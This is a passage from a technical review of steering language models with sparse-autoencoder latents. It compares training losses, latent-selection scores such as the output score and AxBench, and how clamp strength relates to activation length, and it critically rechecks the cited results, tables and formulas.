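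For large models, a preference for linear effects would probably exclude many useful latents. If $g$ were fully linear, raising a latent by a given amount would change the output scores in the same way in every context. Few of the latents Hoang and colleagues tested came close to this, and the causal loss would do little to favour the rest.

### Two rows that contradict the argument

Menon and colleagues checked the linearity argument by clamping an adjective latent to its maximum and passing the resulting shift along one path at a time. They then compared the next-word probabilities with those of the unclamped run and those of the fully clamped run. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If one path carries the clamp's effect, shifting that path alone should give a large divergence from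 the unclamped run and a small one from the fully clamped run.

| Where the shift is applied | Divergence from unclamped run | Divergence from clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path to the output | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention output | 0.000091 | 1.38 |
| MLP output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP output, if only the attention part of its input shifts | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP output, if only the direct part of its input shifts | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

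The first three rows support the argument. Shifting only the MLP's output reproduces almost all of the clamp's effect, and shifting either of the other two outputs has almost no effect.

The MLP's input is $x + \mathrm{attn}(x)$, so the shift can reach the MLP directly from $x$ or through the attention module. The last two rows separate these routes. According to the printed labels, the route through attention reproduces the clamp's effect, and the direct route does almost nothing. Menon and colleagues predict that the direct route produces the effect, yet they write that the results are as they expected.

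The simplest explanation is that the labels of these two rows are swapped. Switching them back would give the direct route divergences of 1.44 and 0.04 and the attention route 0.0048 and 1.53, which is the predicted pattern. An earlier preprint by Menon and colleagues has the same labels and numbers as the revision of February 2025, so if this is a mistake, it predates the revision.

The numbers aren't enough to confirm a swap, though, and the printed version could be correct. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, with weights that sum to one. If every token shifts by the same vector $\delta$ and the attention weights stay the same, the attention output shifts by a fixed matrix times $\delta$. Attention would then carry the clamp linearly to the MLP. Clamping at every token comes close to this situation.

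This possibility also weakens the argument that linear effects must avoid attention, because attention is linear when its weights are fixed, though highly nonlinear when they change. Recomputing the two rows with the code Menon and colleagues published would show which labels are right. If the printed labels are right, the adjective latent works through attention and the explanation for the three categories needs revising.

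Even with the labels exchanged, the test covers only one latent, from an SAE trained with the causal loss. Adjective latents might act through the MLP in any SAE, because the current word determines what follows. Showing that the causal loss favors latents that act through the MLP would require the same five measurements on latents from SAEs trained without that loss.

### Training on the model's output

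The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model during training and minimises the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the SAE in place. Unlike an ordinary SAE's training objective, this objective doesn't penalise reconstruction errors that don't affect the output.

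Training the SAE to preserve the original model's output more directly encourages it to learn latents that affect that output. Each active latent adds to the sparsity penalty, so one that doesn't help preserve the output only increases the loss. The causal loss of Menon and colleagues does not compare the output with the original model's.

Braun and colleagues report that end-to-end SAEs explain the same amount of the model's performance as ordinary SAEs with fewer than half as many active latents per token. Training takes 2.5 times as long because each step also runs the rest of the model. They also trained a variant to match the activations in later layers as well as the final output, which makes the model less likely to reach the right output by an unusual route. This variant's latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

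However, even if an SAE preserves the model's output with all its latents in place, a single latent may not do what its label predicts. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test with city facts, latents from two end-to-end SAEs usually changed a city's continent along with its country.

The toy grammar would be a good test of this method on parts of speech. Swapping one adjective for another doesn't change what may come next, so an end-to-end SAE would gain little from distinguishing the ten adjectives and might represent all of them with one latent. Menon and colleagues discuss end-to-end training as related work but report no end-to-end SAEs for their languages.

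### Penalising the SAE's weights

A change that doesn't involve the model's output at all may also make latents better for steering. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\big)$$

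The top-k SAEs were trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 16,384 latents and $k = 40$. Every decoder direction has a fixed length of one, so the decoder part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder weights shrink.

They drew 300 latents from each SAE, choosing only those they call alive, whose encoder and decoder directions were still broadly similar. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent. They then applied additive steering with a strength of 5 to three prompts per latent. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 whether the text had moved towards the explanation, with 3 meaning no difference from unsteered text. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as successes.

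| | No weight penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alive latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Correlation of explanation score with steering success | 0.060 | 0.144 |

The success rate roughly doubled, but only among latents with a valid explanation. The other 115 latents from the penalised SAE were not tested for steering. If all of them had failed on all three prompts, the rate would have been 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and a difference between 6.3% and 8.0% could easily be due to chance. The true rate for all alive latents may be higher than 8.0%.

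The penalty also removed about 90% of the latents. If the samples are representative, the ordinary SAE would have far more latents that steer successfully, because it has almost ten times as many latents overall. Jedryszek and Crook think this pruning explains most of the improvement, since at $k = 40$ the surviving decoder directions were no closer to perpendicular than those of the ordinary SAE. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

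The correlation in the last row is more relevant to the adjective latent. It measures whether a latent with an accurate explanation is more likely to steer the text in the way its explanation describes. The correlation was indistinguishable from chance without the penalty and statistically significant but still weak with it. Even in the penalised SAE, an experimenter who chose latents by the accuracy of their explanations would be wrong about their effects most of the time.

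Jedryszek and Crook suggest combining the weight penalty with end-to-end training. They tested steering at only one sparsity level on one small model and did not measure whether the steered text stayed grammatical.

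## Finding latents that visibly change a large model's text

Most experimenters use public SAEs for large models as they are instead of training their own with a modified loss, so they need a way to find which of the tens of thousands of latents already affect the text. Researchers usually choose latents by the words that activate them. Menon and colleagues chose the adjective latent this way, and clamping it changed nothing.

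*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes choosing latents by their effect on the model's output. It distinguishes input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which make particular words more likely in its output, and scores each latent for both roles.

### The input score and the output score

Both scores use the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final one. It applies the model's final normalisation, LN, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces the vocabulary scores, to the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$:

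$$\ell_i = W_U^\top\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores as the set $L_i$. The lens skips every layer between the SAE and the output, so $L_i$ contains the tokens that the direction would promote if no later layer changed it.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent from Neuronpedia, a public website with example texts and automatic labels for SAE latents. They note the token with the highest activation in each sentence. If $T_i$ is the collection of these tokens, then

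$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

A latent with a high input score is active on the same words that its decoder direction points to.

The output score requires an intervention. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then run it again with the latent raised by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. In each run, they find the token in $L_i$ that the model ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the vocabulary size, then

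$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank has little influence on the score. A token with a probability of at least 1% can't rank below 100th, and Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996 for any such token. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in probability of the most likely token in $L_i$. On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{normal}}$ is usually close to zero, so one steered run is enough, which takes about six seconds per latent on a single GPU.

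### The "primary" and "hair" latents

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two latents from Gemma 2 and the opening "She saw a":

| | "Primary" latent | "Hair" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Text at low strength | A woman in the distance | A woman in the distance |
| Text at moderate strength | A teacher responsible for teaching someone's son | A girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess |
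| Text at high strength | "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary school" | "hair" over and over |

The "hair" latent is the kind experimenters want for steering, because at moderate strength the text is fluent and mentions hair. The paper describes the "primary" latent as having no meaningful effect, but at high strength the model writes what would normally follow the word "primary". The teacher in the moderate-strength text may be an early sign of this, although the paper counts that text as unchanged.

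The toy grammar predicts the same kind of effect for an adjective latent, which should promote nouns and not adjectives. If the logit lens shows adjectives for such a latent, its output score will be near zero even when clamping it promotes nouns as predicted. A low output score means the latent doesn't promote the words in $L_i$, but it may still promote others.

Some latents score high on both measures, and they often promote words that go with the top word in $L_i$. One latent in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which is further down the list. Arad and colleagues suspect that such latents are less useful for steering, but a part-of-speech latent is expected to promote the words that come next.

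### Where output features are, and what filtering gains

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tend to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, output scores are much higher and input scores are near zero. Both scores are low in the layers between.

The pattern is partly a result of the method. The fewer layers between the SAE and the output, the more likely a direction is to promote the words the logit lens shows. An early latent could have a large effect through later layers and still get an output score of zero because it promotes different words from those the logit lens shows.

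They then tested whether the output score predicts what happens in longer text. For each latent, they generated texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 openings at twelve strengths. They chose the strength that best balanced the number of words from $L_i$ against perplexity. They then measured generation success, the average number of tokens from $L_i$ in a text.

Without filtering, mean generation success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the mean by about 0.4. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the mean. Filtering also helped within the later layers alone, where the mean started at about 0.8, so the improvement does not come only from selecting late layers.

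Part of this gain comes from the experiment's design, because the output score and generation success are both based on words from $L_i$. A latent that reliably turned "She saw a" into a sentence about schools would fail both tests if "school" wasn't on its list. The experiment does show that a single forward pass is enough to predict which latents will produce their listed words in a longer text. Testing whether these latents also steer the text towards a concept that someone else has named requires a benchmark with independent labels.

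### AxBench and the case against SAE steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AXBENCH*, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels. They steered the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

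The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it also runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring when they steered Gemma with an alcohol latent and asked for "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and added a warning about drinking. The response got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5$. When steered with a China latent and asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

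These are the scores on Gemma-2-9B. The last three rows come from the reply by Arad and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
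| SAE latent, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting doesn't use a layer, so its two figures differ only because the two sets of concepts differ. In AxBench, SAE latents scored below even the difference between average activations, a method that only requires averaging over labelled examples.

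Wu and colleagues also used their labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Averaged over both models, choosing latents this way raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that is better at detecting a concept is therefore not necessarily better at steering text toward it.

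AxBench evaluates the labels as well as the latents. Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe what activates a latent, and Wu and colleagues say the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They attribute the SAEs' low scores at least partly to this. In Arad and colleagues' terms, the benchmark includes many input features and gives them low scores because they are not output features.

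### What filtering changed on AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench and kept only latents above an output-score threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the layer-20 score rose 86%, from 0.293 to 0.546. At layer 31, it rose 21%, from 0.387 to 0.470. Few latents have high output scores at layer 20, about halfway through the model, which may be why filtering helped more there.

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered scores with the original AxBench scores. Their unfiltered rerun already scored well above the original, especially at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas AxBench used an OpenAI model.

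Arad and colleagues' description of their scoring suggests another possible cause. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each text's ratings and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test texts and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose two fluent texts are rated for concept, instruction and fluency. One covers the concept but ignores the instruction, so it gets (2, 0, 2), and the other follows the instruction but ignores the concept, so it gets (0, 2, 2). Each text has a harmonic mean of 0, so the AxBench score is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than the AxBench method and often gives a higher one.

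This makes comparisons with the other methods unreliable, since Arad and colleagues copied those scores from AxBench, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 0.293 and 0.546, which both come from the same calculation. Their claim that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method at layer 20 also seems to use the wrong reference. The 90.7% comes from dividing 0.546 by LoRA's 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, which gives 86.7%.

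The filtered scores also appear to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed. An experimenter who can choose any latent that works can ignore the ones that failed, but one who needs a particular concept may find that its latent was filtered out. Even with these advantages, the filtered SAE score at layer 20 is only about half the score for prompting.

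### Better labels instead of a better filter

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, but they mainly changed how latents get their labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict a post's tag from the share of its tokens on which the latent is active. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs.

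With these labels, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but stayed below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the lower overall score comes mainly from less fluent or less relevant answers.

Jørgensen and Hansen credit the improvement to their labels and their choice of latents. This is supported by one of their tests, in which 100 random latents that kept their original Neuronpedia labels had scores largely consistent with AxBench. They incorrectly write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so both studies tuned it.

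The new concepts may also be easier. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, perhaps because Gemma interprets simple tags better. LoRA might also have scored higher with the tags, but its score comes from AxBench's own concepts, so "close to LoRA" compares results on different tasks.

The judge is another source of doubt. It gave a concept score of 0 to a Spain latent that made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and to a cavalry latent that introduced a horse into a sentence about a chicken. Mistakes like these lower the SAEs' scores, but they could also affect the other methods.

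The two replies differ on how much the output score matters. Removing it from Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline made only a modest difference. Latents chosen without it still steered better than random ones, even under their old Neuronpedia labels. This is surprising because choosing latents with labelled data brought no improvement in AxBench. One possible reason is that AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches from a forum.

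Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, and Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2. In both replies, some latents steer much better than AxBench's average, but neither reply shows that SAEs can match prompting or that the selection methods work across models.

### Correlations against measured effects

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested how well correlations predict the size and direction of an effect in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming a country's language. For each task, it regressed the log-probability of the right answer on the activation's component along a latent's decoder direction, then used the slope to predict the effect of moving the activation along that direction.

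The study then made small moves of this kind. For latents with large slopes, the predicted change was typically 132 times the measured change in GPT-2, 272 times in Gemma-2-2B, 298 times in Llama and 400 times in Gemma-2-9B. Choosing latents for their large slopes may exaggerate the gap, but for latents chosen with a different importance test, the slope was still about 22 to 36 times the effect estimated from the gradient.

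The regression often got the direction of the effect wrong too. When the study set single latents to zero, the regression correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in only 17% to 35% of cases. Some of the errors were predictions of no change, which the regression made for latents active only earlier in the prompt because it looked only at the last token. In Llama, the regression missed few clear effects in this way, yet it got the direction right in only 35% of cases. Predictions in the opposite direction are therefore probably common as well, although Llama had only 23 pairs of latent and task with a clear effect.

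A latent can correlate strongly with a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two latents always have the same value, but the later layers use only the second. A regression on the first latent will predict a large effect because the second is high whenever the first is, but raising the first alone will not change the output.

The gradient is a much better predictor. If $F$ is the log-probability of the answer and $h$ is the activation, then a small move of size $\varepsilon$ along $d_i$ changes $F$ by about

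$$\Delta F \approx \varepsilon\, d_i^\top \nabla_h F$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. It predicted the effects of small moves almost exactly, and for single-latent ablations it predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases. For example, after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that ranked first in the importance test barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results well.

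The gradient predicts the effect of steering well only for fairly small changes. In the study, moving activations by a latent's maximum value almost always had an effect in the predicted direction. At five times the maximum, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in most cases. For clamps as strong as the Golden Gate Bridge one, an experimenter should therefore run the model with the clamp instead of relying on the gradient.

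### Forecasting side effects

A latent can promote the intended words and still be a poor choice for steering if its effect varies between prompts or if steering with it changes much else in the output. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict both problems from properties that can be computed without steering. The experiments used 300 latents each from GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

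For each latent, Duan added its decoder direction once, at the last token of many different texts. If $\Delta_c$ is the change in the output scores for text $c$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ texts, the latent's stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_c, \bar\Delta)$$

A value of 1 means the latent changes the output scores in the same direction every time. To measure side effects, Duan counted how many latents in a later layer's SAE changed by more than 0.05, then divided that count by the size of the change in the output scores.

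The predictors included how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, which latents activate with it, and how strongly its direction affects the vocabulary scores through the logit lens. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for latents held out of the fit, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Stability | Number of later latents changed |
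|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 |

These correlations are useful, but the best single predictor of side effects differed between models. It was the crowding of decoder directions in GPT-2 and the direct effect on vocabulary scores in Pythia and Llama. An experimenter therefore has to steer a few hundred latents in a new model to fit the forecast before using it on the others.

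Duan also used the forecasts to select latents, then tested those latents on new texts. In Llama, latents with good forecasts had about a quarter fewer side effects than those with bad ones (0.209 compared with 0.281), but were not significantly more stable. Selecting by forecast improved only stability in Pythia, and improved both measures in GPT-2. In Gemma, it reduced side effects by only 4%.

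The steering was also weak, at a strength of 1. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the selected latents remained more stable, but their advantage on side effects shrank. It is unclear whether these forecasts would hold for clamps at several times a latent's maximum activation.

### Grouping latents by their effects

A low stability value can have different causes. A latent might push the output in two opposite directions depending on the context, or in a different direction every time. To distinguish these cases, Hoang and colleagues compare every pair of the changes in output scores that they recorded when removing a latent in different contexts:

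$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} \cos(\Delta_j, \Delta_k)$$

If $C$ is close to 1, the latent has one consistent effect and is a good candidate for steering. If $C$ is low, they check for other patterns. The changes might lie along one line but point in opposite directions, form a few separate clusters, or vary within a small number of dimensions. If none of these fits, they call the effect diffuse.

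For example, suppose a latent makes nouns more likely in two contexts and less likely by the same amount in two others. Two of the six pairs of contexts have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so $C = -1/3$. The average change is zero, but the negative $C$ indicates that the latent has opposing effects in different contexts.

Consistent effects were rare in all three types of SAE that Hoang and colleagues tested, even though some latents clearly mattered. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary words and the model has to give the right label. On questions that the model had answered correctly, removing nine latents of a top-k SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average. But latents for tasks like this mostly had diffuse effects, so clamping one could damage the model's answers without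 pushing them towards any particular word.

### Checks before a long generation run

These findings suggest running the quickest tests on candidate latents first, starting with the output score, which takes six seconds per latent, or half an hour for 300. For a topic latent, such as one for hair, 0.01 is a reasonable starting threshold. For a part-of-speech latent, the 20 words from the logit lens may be the wrong ones to measure. It would be better to add up the probabilities of all the words the latent is expected to promote, such as nouns for an adjective latent. The prompt also needs to allow those words. A noun rarely comes right after "In my experience,", so an opening that ends in a verb, such as "The farmer sold", would be better.

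The next check compares next-token probabilities with and without the clamp on a few dozen varied prompts. It takes one forward pass per prompt in each condition and requires no text generation. The clamp should have the value planned for the longer run, and both conditions should treat the SAE's reconstruction error the same way. The experimenter records how much the probability of the expected words rises, on what share of prompts it rises, and how similar the changes are across prompts. Repeating the test with random shifts of the same length shows how much of the effect any shift of that size would cause. If the average change is small but individual changes are large, it is worth sorting the prompts by context before rejecting the latent.

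A latent that passes both checks is ready for a short sweep over clamp values. The design of Arad and colleagues, with twelve strengths and 50 openings, produces 600 texts of up to 20 tokens per latent. Unlike a single forward pass, the sweep can reveal effects that build up over several words and the repetition that sets in when a clamp is too strong. Choosing the strength on half of the openings and measuring the effect on the other half, as AxBench does with its instructions, avoids overestimating the effect, because the best of twelve strengths will look better on the texts used to choose it than on new ones. The effect on the second half can also be used to estimate how many sentences the long run needs.

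## How strong a clamp can be before the text breaks down

In strength sweeps on large models, low strengths usually cause no visible change in the text, higher strengths produce the intended effect, and still higher strengths make the model repeat itself or write nonsense. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a "sweet spot" in 2024, outside which the model's abilities decline. Later sweeps on open models show that this range can be narrow.

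### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to recreate the Golden Gate demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a latent for the Eiffel Tower. The latent is in layer 15 of 32, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77. Louapre added its decoder direction, scaled to unit length, at strengths from 0 to about 14. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench.

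| Strength | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Answers like those of the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | More mentions of the tower, with a sharp drop in fluency and relevance |
| Above 10 | Fewer mentions, and loops such as "E E E E E" |

No single clamp strength works well for every prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

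Louapre settled on 8.5 as the best strength and tested it on 400 prompts. The average ratings were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower. For any single answer, the harmonic mean is either 0 or at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have received a 0 on at least one rating.

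These results are also relevant to the adjective latent in the toy grammar, because Menon and colleagues' grid stopped at $v_{\max}$. The Eiffel Tower latent had no visible effect at its recorded maximum of 4.77 and worked best at about 1.8 times that value, so a grid like theirs would have missed its effect.

### Strength relative to the activation

A strength of 8.5 means little without the length of the activation it changes. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rescale the activation before each attention module and MLP, so these modules respond to the shift's size relative to the whole vector. For a clamp with the reconstruction error added back, the relevant ratio is

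$$s = \frac{|c - z_i|\,\|d_i\|}{\|x\|}$$

If the shift is at right angles to the activation, the new vector is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ times as long as the old one. Rescaling then shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of its former size, which is 89% for $s = 0.5$, 71% for $s = 1$ and 45% for $s = 2$. A strong clamp therefore adds its own signal and weakens everything else the model has computed about the text, which may be partly why the text breaks down.

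Louapre found that the average activation length in Llama 3.1 8B grows roughly in proportion to the layer number. It is about 15 at layer 15, so a strength of 8.5 is a little over half the activation's length there. The same strength would be nearly three times the activation's length at layer 3 and less than a third of it at layer 27.

The ratio may also explain why Claude's text stayed coherent at much larger multiples of a latent's maximum than Llama's did. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate feature to ten times its maximum, but Louapre found that Llama almost always produced gibberish above a strength of 20, about four times the Eiffel Tower latent's maximum. The Eiffel Tower latent's maximum is a third of the activation's length. If the Golden Gate feature's maximum is a much smaller fraction of the length of Claude's activations, clamping it to ten times that maximum could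 still shift them only moderately.

But an average length can be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report an average of 1,577 for the prompt tokens in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. A shift of 1,000 should make a typical activation about 1.18 times as long, but they measured 1.57 times. They attribute the difference to generated tokens, whose activations average about 840. However, they measured the 1.57 on prompt tokens too, so it is more likely that a few prompt tokens with extremely long activations raise the average.

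One can estimate a more typical length from the measured ratio. If a shift of length $a$ at right angles makes activations $r$ times as long, their original length was about $a/\sqrt{r^2-1}$. The table applies this to the three models that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, using their measurements for random directions:

| Model | Average length | Estimated typical length | Strength with a clear effect | Strength ÷ typical length |
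|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 820 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 470 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 13 | 10 | 0.8 |

The strengths differ by a factor of fifty, but all of them are between 0.4 and 0.8 times the typical length. Louapre's 8.5 is also in this range, at about 0.6. These are rough estimates for a handful of latents, but they suggest a starting range for a sweep on a new model, from about 0.1 to 1.5 times the median length of the activations.

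### Steady responses and false reversals

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used additive steering, not clamping, on Qwen, with several latents at strengths from −1000 to +1000. Three of their six prompts were introspective, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" The other three were requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre. The researchers counted the answers that contained at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality".

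The table compares a latent labelled "humans creating art" with one labelled "metaphysical questions". Each percentage comes from 72 answers, and "broken" means a loop detector flagged the answer.

| Strength | Art latent: philosophical words | Art latent: broken | Metaphysics latent: philosophical words | Metaphysics latent: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 0% |
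| 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| +500 | 98.6% | 0% | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| +1000 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 88.9% |

The art latent has an almost steady effect. Half of the prompts are introspective, which explains why 50% of the answers contained a philosophical word without steering. At +500, 71 of the 72 answers did, including at least 35 of the 36 about soup, engines and tyres.

With the metaphysics latent clamped at +1000, 88.9% of the answers were loops or jumbled words. Philosophical words almost disappeared, but such text is unlikely to contain the words on any list. An experimenter who looked only at the word counts might conclude that the latent suppresses philosophy at high strengths.

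The same problem can arise with parts of speech. If strengthening an adjective latent first raised the share of nouns and then lowered it, the fall could come from the model repeating a word that isn't a noun. The share should therefore be reported with a measure of damage at every strength. Loop detectors miss much of the damage, so even the art latent's low rates of broken text don't establish that its answers were good. The automated judges rejected one set of those answers as degenerate.

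### When one voice replaces another

Steering may also actually reverse a latent's expected effect. Qwen gave disclaimers in 87.5% of answers without steering, but when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the latent they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", this fell to 34.4% at +500 and zero at +1000. At +500, the model instead wrote about its own deep contemplation, but most of this was the repetitive text described in the detector audit.

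They found a much cleaner example in Gemma-2-2B-it. The latent is labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison", and each row of the table covers 36 answers to the introspective prompts. An answer counts as using a "we" voice if its first three sentences contain at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of these than words like "I" or "my".

| Strength | Disclaimer | "We" voice | Broken |
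|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At −200, every answer used the "we" voice, and the text was about as varied as without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as one coherent voice replacing another. The replacement was only partial, because 61.1% of answers still contained a disclaimer, now in the "we" voice. At −400, the disclaimers almost vanished, but the text became very repetitive.

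The feature's label didn't indicate that the output would use a "we" voice. Someone testing the label would probably have counted disclaimers, found a moderate fall, and missed the larger change to "we". Part-of-speech counts could also miss this change, since "I" and "we" are both pronouns.

We don't know how often latents behave like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents with a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule selected only one, which turned out to produce repetitive text. Qwen's text tends to deteriorate at the strengths that change its style, so the screen is weak evidence about other models.

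### Suppressing three latents at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered Qwen with three latents together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left answers to the practical prompts intact. Suppressing all three at −500 produced recipes and instructions with invented codes in place of content, most of which the loop detector missed. One recipe had the line "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)", and the tyre instructions included "Clamp Clamp (CCL)".

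Three shifts add up to a longer one, so the comparison has to account for length. For unit directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$,

$$\|d_1 + d_2 + d_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2\,(d_1\!\cdot d_2 + d_1\!\cdot d_3 + d_2\!\cdot d_3)}$$

The three cosines are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, which gives a length of 1.91. Steering with all three at −500 therefore moves the activation by about 956, nearly as far as one latent at −1000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with the philosophy latent alone at −1000 and with 50 random directions at the same strength. A detector counted answers with at least two codes in capital letters and brackets, or with "Vc." and a number:

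| Steering in Qwen | Answers with placeholders | Broken | Word variety relative to unsteered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
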